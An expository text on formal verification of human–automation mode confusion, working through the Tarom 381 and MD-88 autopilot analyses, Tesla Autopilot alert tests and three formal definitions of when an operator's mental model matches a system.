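On 24 September 1994, Tarom Flight 381, an Airbus A310 from Bucharest, was approaching Paris Orly. It had a speed protection, similar to the A320's, that could switch the autopilot from a descent to a climb. *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) describes what happened next. The pilots disconnected the autopilot but left on the autothrottle, which kept commanding high thrust. Then, apparently by accident, they set the trim, which holds the nose at an angle without pressure on the controls, to fully nose-up. They held the nose down by hand against the trim, and when they relaxed their grip, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled.

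Bass and colleagues objected that the earlier A320 model, which Rushby had helped to build, did not represent the aircraft itself. It compared the pilot's expectation with the autopilot's mode, but pilots are surprised by the aircraft's movement. Adding that movement makes the model a hybrid system, which combines discrete modes with quantities that change continuously, such as height. Engineers describe the continuous part with differential equations, and formal tools at the time could seldom handle more than five continuous variables. A simulator can handle many more, but Rushby (2016) observed in his lecture that it gives "just one run at a time".

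Bass and colleagues got around this by leaving out the differential equations and also the passage of time. They reasoned that a pilot can follow the dynamics only crudely, so a surprise probably doesn't depend on the exact equations. In their place they wrote simple relations between one step and the next, such as

pitch > 0 → altitude′ > altitude

where the prime marks the value at the next step. If the nose points up, the aircraft will be higher, by any amount. For the speed protection they wrote

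mode = vertical speed ∧ airspeed > maximum → mode′ = climb

if the altitude that the pilots have selected is above the aircraft, and the same with "descend" if it is below. The maximum was 400 with the flaps retracted and 180 with them extended. These numbers were guesses, since the researchers did not know the true values. A separate part of the model represented the pilots, who could extend the flaps only while they intended to descend. The search looked for any run of up to 20 steps in which the pilots intended to descend and the aircraft gained more than 90 units of height in one step.

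The model checker found a counterexample in a fraction of a second, but the flight it described was absurd. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step, which set off the protection, and later fell to zero while the aircraft climbed. No relation in the model limited how fast the speed could change, so Bass and colleagues added one that allowed a change of at most 10 per step, and tied height more closely to pitch. The next counterexample reproduced the known incident. The aircraft is at a height of 3,000 with 3,291 selected, the pilots start to descend and extend the flaps, the maximum speed drops from 400 to 180, and the autopilot switches to a climb. In this run, the aircraft still gains 301 units of height in one step with its nose only a few hundredths of a degree up. The researchers acknowledged that the pitch values were implausible and said further relations could correct them.

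Each added relation has to be true of the aircraft, or it may remove a real surprise along with the false alarms. The researchers noted that even "nose up means higher" fails in a strong downdraught, so the guarantee that comes with a permissive model holds here only in air without such downdraughts. Like the earlier model, this one found only an incident its builders already knew about.

They planned to use a believable counterexample as the starting point for a detailed simulation. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, did this for the Tarom incident. In an agent-based simulation, separate programs play the pilots, the automation and the aircraft, each following its own rules. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby concluded that model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. Bass and colleagues' experience suggests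 a reason. Their model was simple enough to search, but it produced nonsense until someone who knew about flying corrected it. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2014), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation*, reported that both methods found the Tarom surprise and that the simulation found more surprises in the same flight logic.

Simulation tries only some runs, but it found surprises that an exhaustive search did not, because such a search checks only for the violation that the analyst has described. In Bass and colleagues' model, that violation was a strong climb during an intended descent, so the search would not have reported an unexpected loss of speed.

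### Whether the pilot can still change her mind

The Tarom model could be vague about numbers because the surprise was about direction. In other cases safety depends on the numbers themselves. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a driver approaching an intersection when the light turns yellow. The intersection is 10 metres long, the yellow light lasts 4 seconds, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car can brake at 4 m/s², and the speed limit is 24 m/s. At that speed she needs

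1.5 × 24 + 24² / (2 × 4) = 36 + 72 = 108 metres

to stop. If she drives on instead, she covers 4 × 24 = 96 metres before the light turns red, so she clears the intersection only if she was within 86 metres of it. Between 86 and 108 metres away, she will run the red light or break the speed limit whatever she does. At 15 m/s there is no such gap. She can stop in 51 metres, and by accelerating at 2 m/s² she can clear the intersection from as far away as 56.

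A model can't represent this without speed and distance, but keeping their exact values gives it infinitely many states. Oishi and colleagues first calculate the boundaries between regions of speed and distance, then turn each region into a single state, such as "can stop", "can clear the intersection" or "neither", so that an ordinary search works.

Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues had developed the idea for an aircraft display in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, which models a large jet in the last seconds before touchdown, when the autopilot raises the nose in a manoeuvre called the flare. Until the wheels touch, the pilot can press a button to abandon the landing and go around, which partly retracts the flaps and sets the engines to maximum thrust. In the model, the aircraft may fly at 55.6 to 87.5 m/s during the flare, but must fly at 63.8 to 97.7 m/s in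 the go-around. An aircraft flaring at 60 m/s is therefore within its limits for landing, but almost 4 m/s too slow to go around.

For each mode, the researchers calculated the largest region of speeds, heights and flight-path angles from which the autopilot can keep the aircraft within its limits. They did this by solving a differential equation backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the autopilot can't avoid them. Where the flare and go-around regions overlap, the pilot can safely do either. The researchers then divided the flare into discrete states along these boundaries and compared the result with a state machine of what the display shows. If a display shows only "Flare" on both sides of the boundary, the pilot can't tell which side the aircraft is on, and the same button will lead to a safe climb from one side and to a speed below the limit from the other.

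This approach suits an autopilot better than a car. Oishi and colleagues assumed that the human gives only discrete commands, such as pressing a button, while the automation handles all continuous control. A driver using partial automation can turn the wheel at any moment and by any amount, and in the 2008 paper the researchers left continuous human input to later work. They also assumed that the pilot takes in everything on the display, so their comparison finds information that the display lacks but not information that the pilot overlooks.

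### Cars that respond differently to the same road

So far, each mode change in these models has had a definite cause, such as a button or a speed limit. But a car that finds the lane with a camera can behave differently each time it drives the same stretch of road. Bauchwitz and Cummings tested this on a closed track in North Carolina in March 2020, with three 2018 Model 3 cars from a car-sharing service. The driver switched on Autopilot at 35 mph on a straight with painted lanes. The paint then ended, two sharp curves followed, and the driver ignored every alert. Each car did this ten times. The table shows how far into the curves the car was when it first asked the driver to take over.

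| Distance at first alert | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43–172 feet | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 609–768 feet | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 1,240–1,255 feet | 1 | 5 | 4 |

According to Tesla's documentation, the alert should appear within 400 milliseconds of the lane markings disappearing, or about 20 feet of travel at that speed. No car met this limit, and in ten of the 30 trials the car drove on for about 24 seconds before the first alert. The second alert followed after 10 seconds and the third after another 5, as documented, except that car 2 once skipped the second. In all 30 trials, the car eventually stopped safely by itself.

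Some of the variation between cars probably arose because car 2 had a different computer chip and software version from the others. But that can't explain why car 2 gave five very early alerts and five very late ones, since its software did not change during the tests. Bauchwitz and Cummings suspected bright light and the angle of the sun, but the statistical evidence was marginal (p = 0.06). The software is more than six years old, so the distances don't show how Teslas behave now.

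In the made-up car, the single event "lines fade" covers two things that happened far apart on the track. The paint ends, and some time later the software classifies the lane as lost. The analyst should make these separate events, with a new state between them in which the car is steering without lines. The model must let the car stay in that state for a short or long time. The sequence after the first alert can stay fixed, with one extra transition for the skipped alert.

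Unless the manufacturer guarantees a maximum delay, it is safer to set no limit in the model and accept some false alarms. The longest delay observed was 1,255 feet, but an outcome that never occurs in 30 independent trials could still have a true rate of nearly 10 per cent (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe richer models that attach a probability to each outcome, but ten trials per car on one track are far too few to estimate such probabilities for public roads.

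### What fits in a model of a learned system

Bauchwitz and Cummings attributed much of the variation to the car's computer vision, which relies on a neural network. Engineers train such a network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so an analyst has no written rule to copy into a transition table. But the countdown from the first alert to the third behaved like ordinary programmed logic.

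Much of what a driver needs to understand is of this second kind. An analyst can model the mode logic (which buttons and events switch the steering on and off), the handover rules (when the car asks the driver to take over and what it does if the driver doesn't respond) and the operating limits, such as the speed above which Ford's cruise control stops responding to stationary objects. Alotaibi (2024) built such a model of openpilot, an open-source driving assistant, in *A Rigorous Analysis Template Process to Capture the Safety Properties*. He used Event-B, a language for building a model in layers and proving that each new layer is consistent with the one before. The model starts with basic interactions between car and driver, then adds lane keeping and driver monitoring, then cruise control, and finally how long the driver has to intervene.

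Mode logic can become large. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, a simple program for deciding when to change lanes or cross an intersection may start with fewer than five states. After engineers patch it to handle awkward cases, it may become three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each, giving over 8,000 combinations. They call such a program almost impossible to debug, though 8,000 combinations is a small number for a model checker.

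The analyst cannot yet write down how the network will interpret a particular scene, because nobody has a precise specification of what a lane line looks like in every light. One approach is to generate the scenes. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) uses photorealistic simulated terrain and weather to calculate which positions an air taxi that lands by camera could reach, and then tests the result in a range of simulated conditions. The conclusions apply to real landings only as far as the simulated images resemble real ones, and a simulation can easily leave out the kind of glare that may have affected the Teslas.

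Another approach is to learn a state machine from the component's behaviour. Hajnorouzi and colleagues compare their model of a simulated driver with similar models that researchers have learned from neural networks. They note that exact learning is infeasible in their case because a finite state machine can't express everything the simulated driver does. They propose testing the learned model against the full simulation and feeding any failures back into the learner, but they had not yet tried this in their case study. Such an approximation may leave out real behaviour, in which case a search that finds no violation proves nothing about the component.

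The cautious alternative is to treat the network's output as a free choice, so that at every step it may or may not detect the lane, the truck or the red light. This keeps the guarantee of a permissive model and is often good enough for finding mode confusion, where what matters is whether the driver will know that the steering has stopped, whatever the cause. It is much less useful for checking drivers' beliefs about what the car can do. Five of the nine Iowa commuters expected Autopilot to stop at a red light. If a newer car relies on a network to detect the light, the free-choice model allows the car either to stop or to drive through, so the search will report a mismatch for those drivers even if the car misses only one light in a million.

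## Running the two models side by side in an autopilot example

Once an analyst has written both models, a program can run them on the same events and report any point where they differ. Rushby did this for the autopilot of the MD-88, a twin-engine airliner, in an analysis he presented in 1999 and published in 2002. The example is small enough that a reader can follow all of it and see where its conclusions are weaker than they look.

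### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

The MD-88's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, it climbs at a rate the pilot sets with a wheel, and in airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate maintains the chosen airspeed. In hold mode, it stays at its current altitude. Separately, the pilot can arm an altitude capture, which ends the climb at the altitude selected on the control panel. If the capture is not armed, the aircraft climbs indefinitely in vertical speed or airspeed mode.

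The autopilot also has a levelling mode, labelled ALT CAP, which smooths the end of the climb. If the capture is armed, the autopilot enters this mode automatically near the selected altitude and disarms the capture. Levelling mode will still stop the aircraft at the right altitude, as long as nobody changes the mode.

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators. The researchers observed five deviations from the assigned altitude, and Everett Palmer of NASA described one in detail. The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the capture, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered levelling mode, and "ALT" disappeared from the part of the display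 that shows what is armed. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with no capture armed.

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly. In real traffic, a controller could have assigned that altitude to another aircraft.

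Nobody can react to a display in a tenth of a second. According to the lecture slide *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot wanted to level off less abruptly, looked at the altimeter and the mode display, and was already reaching for the wheel when the mode changed. New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* quotes Palmer's broader conclusion that the crews seemed to know what the aircraft was doing but not what the automation was doing. Palmer wanted displays to show the aircraft's predicted vertical path instead of cryptic mode labels.

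### Two variables and one belief

Rushby wrote his models for Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a search program from Stanford University. The system model has only two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. It leaves out the climb rate and airspeed, and represents altitude only through two events, "near" and "arrived".

The expectation model is based on two things a pilot might believe. The first is that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The second is that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot disarms it. The model needs only one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the pilot believes a capture is on. She may well know about levelling mode, but she thinks of it as part of how the capture works.

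The program runs both models on the same six events:

| Event | What changes in the autopilot | What changes in the pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | Nothing |
| Pilot selects airspeed | Pitch mode becomes airspeed | Nothing |
| Pilot selects hold | Pitch mode becomes hold | Nothing |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Armed becomes disarmed, or the reverse | On becomes off, or the reverse |
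| Aircraft gets near the selected altitude | If armed: pitch mode becomes levelling, capture disarms | Nothing |
| Aircraft arrives at the selected altitude | If armed or levelling: pitch mode becomes hold, capture disarms | Becomes off |

These rules are deliberately permissive. They allow impossible flights, such as one that arrives at an altitude before getting near it, but including these flights cannot hide a violation. A rule that is wrong about the autopilot can hide one, and Rushby, whose purpose was to explain the method, wrote that he had "no idea" whether his rules matched the real MD-88.

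The expectation model was also his own hypothesis. The captain's remark supports it slightly, because the captain concluded that the capture had never armed. A pilot who did not know that an armed capture could disappear by itself would draw the same conclusion.

The last ingredient is the condition that must hold between the two models. It would be a mistake to require that the pilot believes in a capture exactly when the autopilot has one armed. That condition would fail on every normal climb, as soon as the aircraft entered levelling mode. Rushby therefore treated a capture as being in force if either setting would make the aircraft level off:

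belief = (capture armed ∨ pitch mode = levelling)

This must be true in every reachable state. Researchers have since proposed stricter definitions of agreement, but this one is enough to find the captain's surprise.

### Three events to a surprise

Murφ starts with vertical speed selected and no capture armed, then tries the events in every order. It found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

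| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot believe it will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

This is what happened to the captain, apart from his switch to airspeed mode, which makes no difference. Under the rules, any of the pilot's four actions would break the agreement once the aircraft is in levelling mode.

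Rushby and colleagues also showed how to find this mismatch by hand. They drew the autopilot with four states (hold, capture not armed, capture armed, and levelling) and the pilot's model with three, because the pilot does not distinguish the last two. They then merged those two states in the autopilot's diagram. The merged state has two arrows labelled "vertical speed or airspeed", one returning to the same state and the other leading to a state with no capture. The pilot's diagram has only the returning arrow. The extra arrow is easy to spot in a diagram this small, but not in one with thousands of states.

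### Each repair uncovers another mismatch

Leveson and Palmer (1997) analysed this case before Rushby, in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. They proposed describing the software's behaviour in a formal but readable language, then searching the description for features that lead operators into mistakes. They searched the MD-88 description by hand for features such as mode changes that no operator commands. This led them to the automatic switch to levelling mode and its confusing effect on the capture.

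Their method has the advantage that nobody has to guess what the pilot believes. They also suggested repairing the autopilot by keeping the capture armed until it entered hold mode, instead of letting levelling mode disarm it. The captain could then have turned the wheel at any point and still levelled off at 5,000 feet.

Rushby put this repair into his model and ran the search again. A mismatch now took only two events, with the pilot pressing the capture button and then selecting hold. Entering hold mode now disarms the capture, but the pilot believes it is still armed. Suppose a controller asks a crew climbing to 5,000 feet to stop at 3,000 for a while. The captain selects hold, leaves 5,000 in the window, and later resumes the climb. He expects the aircraft to stop at 5,000, but it doesn't. The repair created this problem.

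Rushby inspected Leveson and Palmer's own description and found the flaw there too, so his translation had not introduced it. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might violate other goals and that the designers would have to check for this. They had also foreseen that the autopilot might switch rapidly back and forth between pitch modes. With their repair, a pilot who turns the wheel near 5,000 feet gets vertical speed mode with the capture still armed, so the autopilot can return to levelling mode at once and cancel her choice. Rushby's search cannot detect this as a mismatch, because the single variable in the pilot's model tracks only whether the climb will end.

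To remove the new mismatch, Rushby made hold mode suspend the capture without disarming it. He could equally have changed the pilot's expectation, and he noted that several interpretations were reasonable. The search then returned another sequence, in which the pilot presses the capture button, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and she presses the button again. She believes she has cancelled the capture, but the aircraft is still in levelling mode, so this time it levels off when she expects it to continue.

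The original design also contained a version of this mismatch, but the program had not reported it because it stops at the first violation it finds. An analyst who stops after fixing the problem shown by one counterexample may therefore miss others.

Rushby called the best solution to this "not obvious". For simplicity, he added a guard, a condition that must be true before a rule can apply, so that the rule for the capture button applied only outside levelling mode. Murφ then found no errors after exploring 7 states and applying the rules 41 times in 0.23 seconds. The seven states are levelling mode and the six combinations of pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed or hold) with capture on or off. Applying six rules in each state would give 42 applications, but the guard blocks the capture button's rule in levelling mode.

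The guard is a weaker repair than this result suggests. Rushby described it as making the autopilot ignore the button in levelling mode. But the same rule also updates the pilot's belief, so the guard blocks both changes. This amounts to assuming that the pilot knows the button won't work, although her mental model does not include levelling mode. If only the autopilot ignores the press, she still believes that she has cancelled the capture, and the same three events produce the same mismatch. A better repair would let the button cancel the capture, by returning the autopilot to vertical speed mode with nothing armed. Working through the rules by hand again gives seven states, none with a mismatch.

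Searching by machine is still useful, since it found two problems in repaired designs within seconds. But a result of "no error found" holds only for the rules as written, and one rule here stopped the modeled pilot from doing something a real pilot could do.

### A pilot who forgets

So far the pilot has had a perfect memory. Rushby next added his belief-flipping rule, which he called "whoops". It represents a pilot who misremembers whether a capture is on, rather than just forgetting. The search naturally found many violations.

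Rushby then gave the pilot a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. Before each action, she sets her belief to match the light. The condition still fails immediately after every "whoops", before she can look at the light. He therefore required agreement only after each of her four actions, instead of in every state. He reasoned that a wrong belief matters when she acts on it, since that is when she needs to predict what her action will do. With this change, and with the guard still in place, the search found no errors.

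The first of two problems with this result is timing. In the model, the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, so nothing can happen in between. In the simulator, the mode changed after the captain looked at the display and before his hand reached the wheel. The MD-88 already had an equivalent of Rushby's light, since the letters "ALT" were visible only while the capture was armed. If an analyst adds the light and the careful pilot to the original design, the captain's sequence passes the check, because the modeled pilot sees that the light is off, turns the wheel and knows that the aircraft will not stop. To represent what really happened, the analyst has to make "read the light" and "act" separate events and let the aircraft approach the altitude between those events.

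The relaxed requirement also misses cases where a pilot comes to harm by doing nothing. Suppose no capture is armed, but she wrongly remembers arming one and does nothing as the aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet. The requirement never applies because no action follows her mistake. Rushby had a separate check that would detect this. It requires the autopilot to be in hold mode whenever the aircraft reaches the target altitude and the pilot thinks a capture has just finished. He reported that his final design passed this check only if there were no "whoops" events.

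This second problem is worse for cars. In the made-up example, the driver presses the power button, and her belief then matches the car's actual state. The lane lines fade later, without any further action from her. A requirement that applies only after her actions would miss the mismatch on the unpainted road, which is the one most likely to hurt her.

### A procedure to reuse

With those corrections, an analyst can apply the method to other systems as follows.

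1. Choose one question that the operator needs to answer, such as "Will the aircraft stop at the selected altitude?" or "Is the car steering?"
2. Write the system model with only the variables that affect the answer. Give each event a rule, including events that the operator does not cause.
3. Write the expectation model with as few variables as possible, and run it on the same events. If the operator is unaware of an event, her belief must not change when it happens.
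4. State which combinations of system variables correspond to each belief, and require the two to agree. If the requirement applies only at certain moments, check that the operator can't come to harm by doing nothing at the others.
5. Search every reachable state. Read each counterexample as a story and decide whether the real system could behave that way and whether a real operator could believe what the model says she believes.
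6. Change the system, the display or the expectation, and repeat the whole search, because a repair can create a mismatch or reveal one that was there before.
7. When the search finds nothing, check that the rules still let the operator do everything she can do in reality, including pressing a button that no longer works.

The work in steps 5 and 6 is quick once the models exist. Rushby's versions had between 7 and 14 states, none took more than 0.25 seconds to search, and he described each round of changes as taking minutes. These times are a poor guide to how long a complete autopilot would take, because the example is so small. Rushby noted that searches of tens of millions of states were already routine for hardware and communication protocols.

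### When the expectation is only a guess

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, objected that this approach depends on assumptions about mental models. They replaced the pilot's mental model of the autopilot with a record of which mode changes she has noticed. Their models are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to mark the current state. One token marks the autopilot's state and another marks the state the pilot thinks it is in. If the autopilot changes mode without her noticing, the tokens separate, and a later transition that needs both in the same place can no longer occur. A program can search for these blocked transitions.

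This still requires some guesses, but fewer. Pizziol and colleagues assumed that the pilot understands the autopilot's logic perfectly and only misses some changes, so their method would not reveal a false belief about the logic. However, unlike Rushby with the MD-88, they tested their predictions on people. They found three potential conflicts in an autopilot of their own design and put ten pilots through all three in a simulator. Eight pilots did not notice the first conflict, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the other two, but three handled the second incorrectly, and only one said he had understood what the autopilot was doing in the third.

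In a follow-up, *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, Rushby (2001) studied a different and very widely used airliner and reached a conclusion that does not depend on guessing what pilots believe. He took the autopilot's logic from published descriptions by Degani and colleagues. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet in vertical speed mode and enters its levelling mode at 25,000. At 26,000 feet, the pilot selects a new altitude. Rushby compared what the aircraft does with two expectations. One was a rule of thumb pilots could pick up from experience, that in levelling mode the aircraft always goes to the selected altitude. The other came from the training manual, which implies that the aircraft returns to vertical speed mode and stops only at an altitude still ahead of it.

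| New altitude | What the aircraft does | Rule of thumb | Training manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 25,500 feet | Descends and levels off | Correct | Wrong: predicts an unlimited climb |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit | Wrong: predicts a descent | Correct |

A crew had encountered the last of these cases in 1989. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. They selected the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly until, at 28,500 feet, the controller asked about their altitude. As with the MD-88, the search had rediscovered a known incident. Rushby also disclosed that he had switched off some rules to get a counterexample resembling his scenarios, because the one the program found with all the rules on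 was much shorter.

More importantly, no mental model based on what the pilot can see will predict this autopilot correctly in every case. The training manual's model would have warned the 1989 crew, but it fails when a pilot at 26,000 feet selects 25,500. The aircraft descends if levelling began at 25,000 feet and climbs without limit if it began at 25,800, because the autopilot stores the altitude at which it entered levelling mode and compares the new selection with it. The stored altitude is never displayed, so the pilot sees the same displays in both cases. The pilot could in theory note the altimeter reading whenever the mode changes, but Rushby did not consider this realistic for someone who is also flying the aircraft.

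Rushby concluded that the design was unacceptable. The 1989 crew proposed that the autopilot should refuse to climb above the last assigned altitude. He thought this would have prevented their incident but would still leave pilots without a simple, accurate model. He preferred either a light showing whether the aircraft will level off, or a redesign in which turning the altitude dial in levelling mode always sends the aircraft to the new altitude.

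## Deciding what counts as a match

Rushby's condition for the MD-88 is that the pilot expects a capture exactly when the aircraft will level off. It covers only one question about one autopilot, so an analyst studying another system has to write a new condition and can easily leave something out. A general definition of when an operator's model is good enough would avoid this.

A definition of a match has to accept an operator's model that is simpler than the system's, as long as the simplification never misleads the operator. Hardly any operator would pass if the two models had to be identical. Degani, the researcher whose cruise control carried him into an intersection, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, give an example of a misleading simplification in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*. A vehicle transmission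 has eight internal states. The driver pushes a lever to move between low, medium and high gear, and within each gear a computer shifts among two or three torque levels. The driver has no reason to care about the torque level itself, but it determines what happens when she pushes the lever up from low gear. The first two torque levels lead to medium and the third leads to high. A driver whose model contains only the three gears cannot tell which one she will get, so the definition has to reject that model.

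Researchers have proposed at least three definitions of a match. The definitions agree on easy cases but differ on some important ones, as a small example can show.

### A car that goes from hands-free to hands-on

An imaginary car has two steering modes. In hands-free mode the driver may take her hands off the wheel, and in hands-on mode the car only helps while she holds it. When a stretch of road approved for hands-free driving ends, the car automatically switches to hands-on mode and stays there until the driver turns the system off and on again, which she does only on approved roads.

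| State | What leads out of it |
|---|---|
| Off | Button → Hands-free |
| Hands-free | Button → Off; let go → Hands-free; approved road ends → Hands-on |
| Hands-on | Button → Off |

"Let go" means that the driver takes her hands off the wheel and the car keeps steering. She can take her hands off in any state, but the car keeps steering only in hands-free mode, so "let go" cannot occur in the other states.

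The manufacturer is considering two versions. In one, a chime sounds when the car falls back. In the other, nothing marks the change.

### Machine, user model and display

Heymann and Degani check the machine, the user's model and the display together. The analyst first divides the machine's states into the modes that the user must be able to tell apart, here off, hands-free and hands-on. For each event, the display may show the user the event itself, show only that one of several events has happened, or show nothing. For example, if the car used the same chime to tell her to watch the road, she would know only that one of two things had happened.

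A program runs the machine and the user's model side by side, and moves the user's model only when the display shows something. Write q for the machine's state, p for the state of the user's model at the same moment, and display(e) for what the user sees of an event e. The check fails if the program can reach a pair (q, p) with any of these faults:

| Fault | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The user believes the wrong mode | mode(q) ≠ mode(p) |
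| Something visible can happen that her model has no transition for | e is possible at q and visible, but display(e) is not possible at p |
| She expects an action of hers to work when it doesn't | a is a user action that is possible at p but not at q |

Heymann and Degani set this out in a NASA report that covers only the first two faults, which they call error states and blocking states. Their 2007 work also requires the model to be right about which of the user's own actions are available.

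In the silent car, a driver who presses the button believes she is in hands-free mode. When the approved road ends, the car switches to hands-on mode but the display shows nothing, so the program reaches the pair (hands-on, hands-free), which is an error state. More training would not help her, because a user's model can be correct only if every state the machine could have reached after the same visible history belongs to the same mode. After a single button press, the silent car could be in either mode. With the chime, a driver who knows what the sound means can always tell which mode the car is in.

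### What must not happen and what must

In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) start from the motto "The user must not be surprised". A system can surprise its user by doing something she thought impossible or by not doing something she expected. To capture both kinds of surprise, they use CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language that describes a process by the events it takes part in.

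A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A failure is a pair (s, X), which means that after the trace s, the process may refuse every event in the set X. The mental model matches if

traces(perceived system) ⊆ traces(mental model)

failures(perceived system) ⊆ failures(mental model)

The system matches the model if it never does anything the model excludes and never refuses anything the model requires it to accept. Computer scientists then say that the system refines the model, just as a correct program refines its specification. On this definition, mode confusion is any case where the system does not refine the model.

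Both sides of the comparison pass through two filters, one that keeps only what the user can sense and one that keeps only what matters for safety. Bredereke and Lankenau worked on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair in Bremen that shares control with its user. Its sensors detect a wall behind the chair, which the user may not see. The wheelchair's exact speed near an obstacle makes no difference to safety, so they record every speed above 80 centimetres per second as "fast".

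In the silent car, the pair (⟨button⟩, {let go}) is a failure, because after one press the car may already have fallen back to hands-on. If a driver thinks the car stays hands-free until she switches it off, her model does not include this failure, so the car does not refine her model.

The definition can also help locate the cause of a mismatch. If the car with the chime still produces one, the analyst repeats the comparison with a driver whose senses miss nothing. If the mismatch disappears, the original driver failed to hear or notice the chime. If it remains, she has a wrong idea of the car. If the full models match but the safety-relevant versions do not, she knew about the fallback but left it out when she simplified her model. Knowing the cause helps in choosing between a louder chime and a better manual.

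Two critics, Hourizi and Johnson, had argued that the real problem in cockpits is a "knowledge gap", in which people don't perceive enough to keep track of the mode. Bredereke and Lankenau replied that their definition covers this because it accounts for the user's senses. It does, but in practice they first make sure the senses lose no information and then merge them into the system model. An analyst who follows this procedure without testing whether drivers hear the chime will find no mismatch for drivers who miss it.

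### The same commands, and no unexpected observations

Sébastien Combéfis, Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Charles Pecheur and colleagues developed the most recent of the three definitions, full control. They divide events into commands, which the operator gives; observations, which the system produces and the operator can notice; and internal steps, which the operator can neither cause nor notice. A mental model gives full control if, after any history that both the system and the model can perform, the two offer exactly the same commands and the model allows every observation the system can then produce.

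If such a history can take the system to state s and the mental model to state m, then

commands(s) = commands(m)

observations(s) ⊆ observations(m)

The first line requires the operator to know every command that works and to try no others. Combéfis and colleagues found this demanding and also used a weaker version, in which she needs to know only the commands relevant to what she wants to do. The second line requires her to allow for every observation that can occur, but she still has full control if she also allows for some that never come.

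After one press of the button in the silent car, the hands-free state allows "button" and "let go", while the hands-on state allows only "button". No mental model can match both, so none gives full control of the car, however well the driver knows it.

Combéfis and colleagues also used the definition in reverse, to check whether a system supports a task. They swapped the roles of commands and observations, so the system must accept every command the task calls for, and the task must be prepared for exactly the observations the system can produce. Checking only that the system can perform every sequence of events in the task would miss some failures. Suppose an operator gives a command and needs to see a confirmation before she can continue. If the command sometimes takes the system to a state where no confirmation comes, the sequence is possible but she may be left waiting. The system may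 also accept commands the task doesn't need. For example, a lamp with a dimmer supports the task of switching a lamp on and off, because someone doing only that never uses the dimmer.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the three definitions to five combinations of car and driver.

| Car | What the driver believes | Heymann and Degani | Refinement in CSP | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
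| Chime | It chimes when it falls back | Match | Match | Match |
| Silent | It stays hands-free until she switches it off | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Silent | It can fall back without telling her | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| Chime | It chimes when it falls back, and pings when hands-free returns | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Silent, with "let go" left out of both models | It stays hands-free until she switches it off | Mismatch | Match | Match |

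Only refinement accepts the driver who knows that the silent car can fall back unannounced, because her model contains the same hidden choice as the car. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that she then has to keep every possibility in mind, and that the possibilities can multiply if nothing resolves them for a long time. They recommend that designers allow as few hidden choices as they can. Heymann and Degani's check and full control both reject the combination, which is the more useful answer for a driver deciding whether to take her hands off the wheel.

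The checks disagree the other way about the driver who waits for a ping. The car never returns to hands-free by itself, so the ping never comes. Refinement fails because she counts on an event that the car never produces. Full control reports a match because it allows her to expect observations that never occur. Heymann and Degani's check also reports a match, unless the analyst extends its last test to cover automatic changes as well as the user's own actions.

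Waiting for a ping is harmless, since she has her hands on the wheel in the meantime. But drivers in Ford's tests expected a drifting car to steer itself back. If the analyst writes "car steers back" as an observation, this belief will satisfy full control too, because the drivers merely allow for something that the car never does. Refinement does detect the mismatch. The analyst has to word the belief carefully, though, because a driver who thinks that the car *may* steer back needs a model with a hidden choice between a car that does and one that doesn't, and that model matches. CSP can express the difference between "may" and "will", but full control can't.

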